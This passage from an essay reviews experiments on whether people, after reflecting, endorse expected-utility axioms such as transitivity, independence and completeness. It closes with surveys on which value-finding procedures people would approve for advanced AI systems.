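To find out who would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck added the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would pick green over red. Subjects accepted the axioms about 85% of the time, with 83% accepting transitivity and 83% accepting independence. They accepted the opposites only about 10% of the time. But although 60% of subjects accepted all six axioms, only 39% of subjects accepted all six and rejected every opposite, as Nielsen and Rehbeck report in an appendix.

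The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, most of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Accepting a rule did not make subjects more likely to follow it. They broke accepted rules 30% of the time and refused rules 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once.

Finally, each subject saw each rule she had accepted and broken, next to the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people that tested only independence and its opposite.

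| Rule accepted and then broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

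In the laboratory, people sided with the axioms much more often than with their own choices, and the axioms' opposites received much less support. Support for transitivity is particularly clear. The economist Simon Varaine has since reproduced and replicated the study, focusing on how support differs between axioms.

The support for independence is much weaker. Online, people changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and they did so just as often for its opposite. The opposite is an absurd rule that requires a student who prefers law to teaching to prefer a raffle ticket for a teaching job to a ticket with the same chance of winning a law job. Almost the only reason to follow it is having agreed to it a few minutes earlier. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who accepted the opposite tended to understand the task less well. But if confusion and deference can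 produce that many revisions for an absurd rule, the same rate for independence is little evidence that people endorse it. The better evidence is that 75% of the online subjects accepted independence in the first place, compared with 25% for its opposite.

The online subjects also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it. If careful thought favoured independence, one would expect the opposite pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret. People who sided with independence also decided faster, after about 28 seconds rather than 41, which could mean they were more certain or had thought less.

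Benjamin and colleagues think the way the rules were displayed may have made them more appealing. A rule drawn in coloured circles looks simple and logical, and the display doesn't remind people why they might want to break it, such as the regret of losing a guaranteed prize. The opposite rules don't correct for this, because they don't give people a good reason to reject the axiom either. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* sets out a related experiment, which tests whether people are more or less likely to regard a violation as a mistake when they can easily see how two gambles' possible prizes match up.

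The subjects were also choosing only between sums of money. When they broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives, they changed their choices to fit it 78% of the time and dropped the rule only 2% of the time. Sen's polite dinner guest, who never takes the largest piece of cake, breaks this rule too. The subjects might well have stood by their choices if those choices had involved manners, as the guest's does.

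### Showing people the same choice twice

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to judge an axiom without reading a statement of it. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, where each payoff was the amount they could spend every year from age 65. The same plans appeared in several forms. For example, a plan might offer a half chance of a further half chance of some payoff in one form, and a quarter chance of that payoff in another. Expected utility theory treats these as the same, but 25% of students chose one plan in one form and 43% chose it in the other.

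The researchers divided independence into six requirements, each simple enough for students to see its point without an explanation, and added transitivity. When a student had answered two forms of a question differently, they showed her both answers together and asked whether it made sense to make the same choice in both or different ones. She could change either answer, both or neither.

Students also saw some pairs that they had already answered consistently, which measured how often people change an answer just because somebody asks about it. The 237 students who came back two to four weeks later to repeat the exercise changed an answer in 1.9% of consistent pairs and revised towards consistency in 46.0% of inconsistent pairs.

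Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. More than half of the students had said they could imagine preferring three prizes in a cycle, but when they saw cycles in their own choices, they replaced 73% of them with a ranking. This supports the view that most people would repair the traveller's preferences if they noticed the problem.

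When students made their answers consistent, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation fits Carlsmith's view that reflection partly creates a person's values. When students refused to change their answers, they usually said that the two situations really were different.

Reflection didn't increase students' support for one requirement. Suppose a student has to plan at 35 how she will invest at 50. Her choice between a safe and a risky investment at 50 should not depend on whether she also had to turn down a completely safe plan at 35. Students violated this requirement in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Thornley's policy for people with gaps in their preferences also lets options they have turned down affect later choices. The students don't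 seem to have been following any single policy, since about as many of their choices became bolder as became more cautious. But for some of them, the option they had given up still affected their choices after several chances to reconsider.

This design doesn't entirely remove the pressure to be consistent. Students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different option in the other, and Benjamin and colleagues later thought this wording might suggest an error. The matching options also had the same letters in both forms, so a student could have matched the letters without thinking about the plans.

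An experimenter can avoid nearly all of this pressure by letting people choose again. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their average score on an index of consistency with expected utility, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. That is only about a quarter of the possible improvement, though it would probably have been larger if people could have revised every choice. So reflection seems to move people towards expected utility even when nobody mentions an axiom, but much less than when someone does.

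Benjamin and colleagues found that students' first answers in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%. Even among students who faced the same sums of money both times, final answers matched only 77.7% of the time, up from 72.5% for first answers. Reflection therefore did much more to make a student's choices consistent with each other than to make them the same a few weeks later. We would expect this if reflection could lead a student to any of several consistent sets of preferences, as it could for some of Freivogel's simulated agents.

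### Declining to rank

None of these experiments tests completeness, the axiom that a defender of weaker orderings most wants to reject. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to pick one gamble from every set, and Benjamin and colleagues assume completeness. The student who can't rank law against music would have had to pick one each time, and if she picked differently on another screen, her choices would have looked like a mistake.

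Benjamin and colleagues let students refuse to rank options they had placed in a circle, by ticking a box that said "I do not want to rank these options!" Students ticked it 27% of the time. In 46% of these refusals, they said they didn't know which option they preferred, and in another 14% they said ranking was extremely hard. They said the options were all equally good in only 15% of refusals, so most refusals don't seem to reflect indifference.

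But a student who says "I don't know" may have a real gap in her preferences, may not have worked out her preference yet, or may be tired after an hour of questions. An experimenter could first rule out indifference by adding a small bonus to one of the options. If the student still refused to rank them, the experimenter could let her delay the choice, give her more information, and ask again. If she refused even then, that would be much better evidence that reflection can leave gaps.

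### Approving a method of reflection

People can also have opinions about how to find better values. In 2023, researchers reported a survey of 1,000 people in the United States about which values to put into smarter-than-human AI systems acting as assistants, government advisers or robots. They concluded that people may be open to such systems following a process for coming up with better values, and that the current default way of choosing an AI system's values would lead to the outcome people liked least.

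Related surveys asked about seven ways to settle moral disagreements: democracy, maximising happiness, maximising consent, thinking for a long time, debates between well-intentioned experts, relying on world-class experts, and seeking agreement from friends and family. Several could serve as one round of HRH, and most could return a rule or a policy as easily as a set of numbers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to defer to reflection, but it shows only approval in the abstract. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also approved of rules in the abstract, then broke them as often as people who had rejected them. A closer test would show people a verdict they disliked, explain that their favourite procedure had produced it, and ask whether they would rather accept the verdict or give up the procedure.

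### From two hours to centuries

Of these subjects, the Cornell students who returned took part the longest, spending about two hours in the laboratory and going through eight rounds of reconsideration. Their inconsistencies had not settled by the end. Benjamin and colleagues say they don't know whether more rounds would have removed the remaining inconsistencies or whether some would have persisted.

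They assume that conditions closer to the ideal lead to choices closer to what ideal reflection would endorse, but acknowledge that this could be false. Suppose the woman with the job offer overestimates both the salary abroad and how lonely she would be there. The two errors may roughly cancel. If a friend corrects only her salary estimate, she is better informed but more likely to make the wrong choice.

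The subjects also had much less freedom than people in idealised reflection would have. They worked alone, and could keep or drop the rules on the screen but not propose others. Even the deliberators in HRH can change how the next round works. An experiment closer to idealised reflection would let a group write its own rules, help its members work out what the rules imply, and bring them back over several months to change the rules or how they discuss them. It would also have to let them decide what kind of answer to give.
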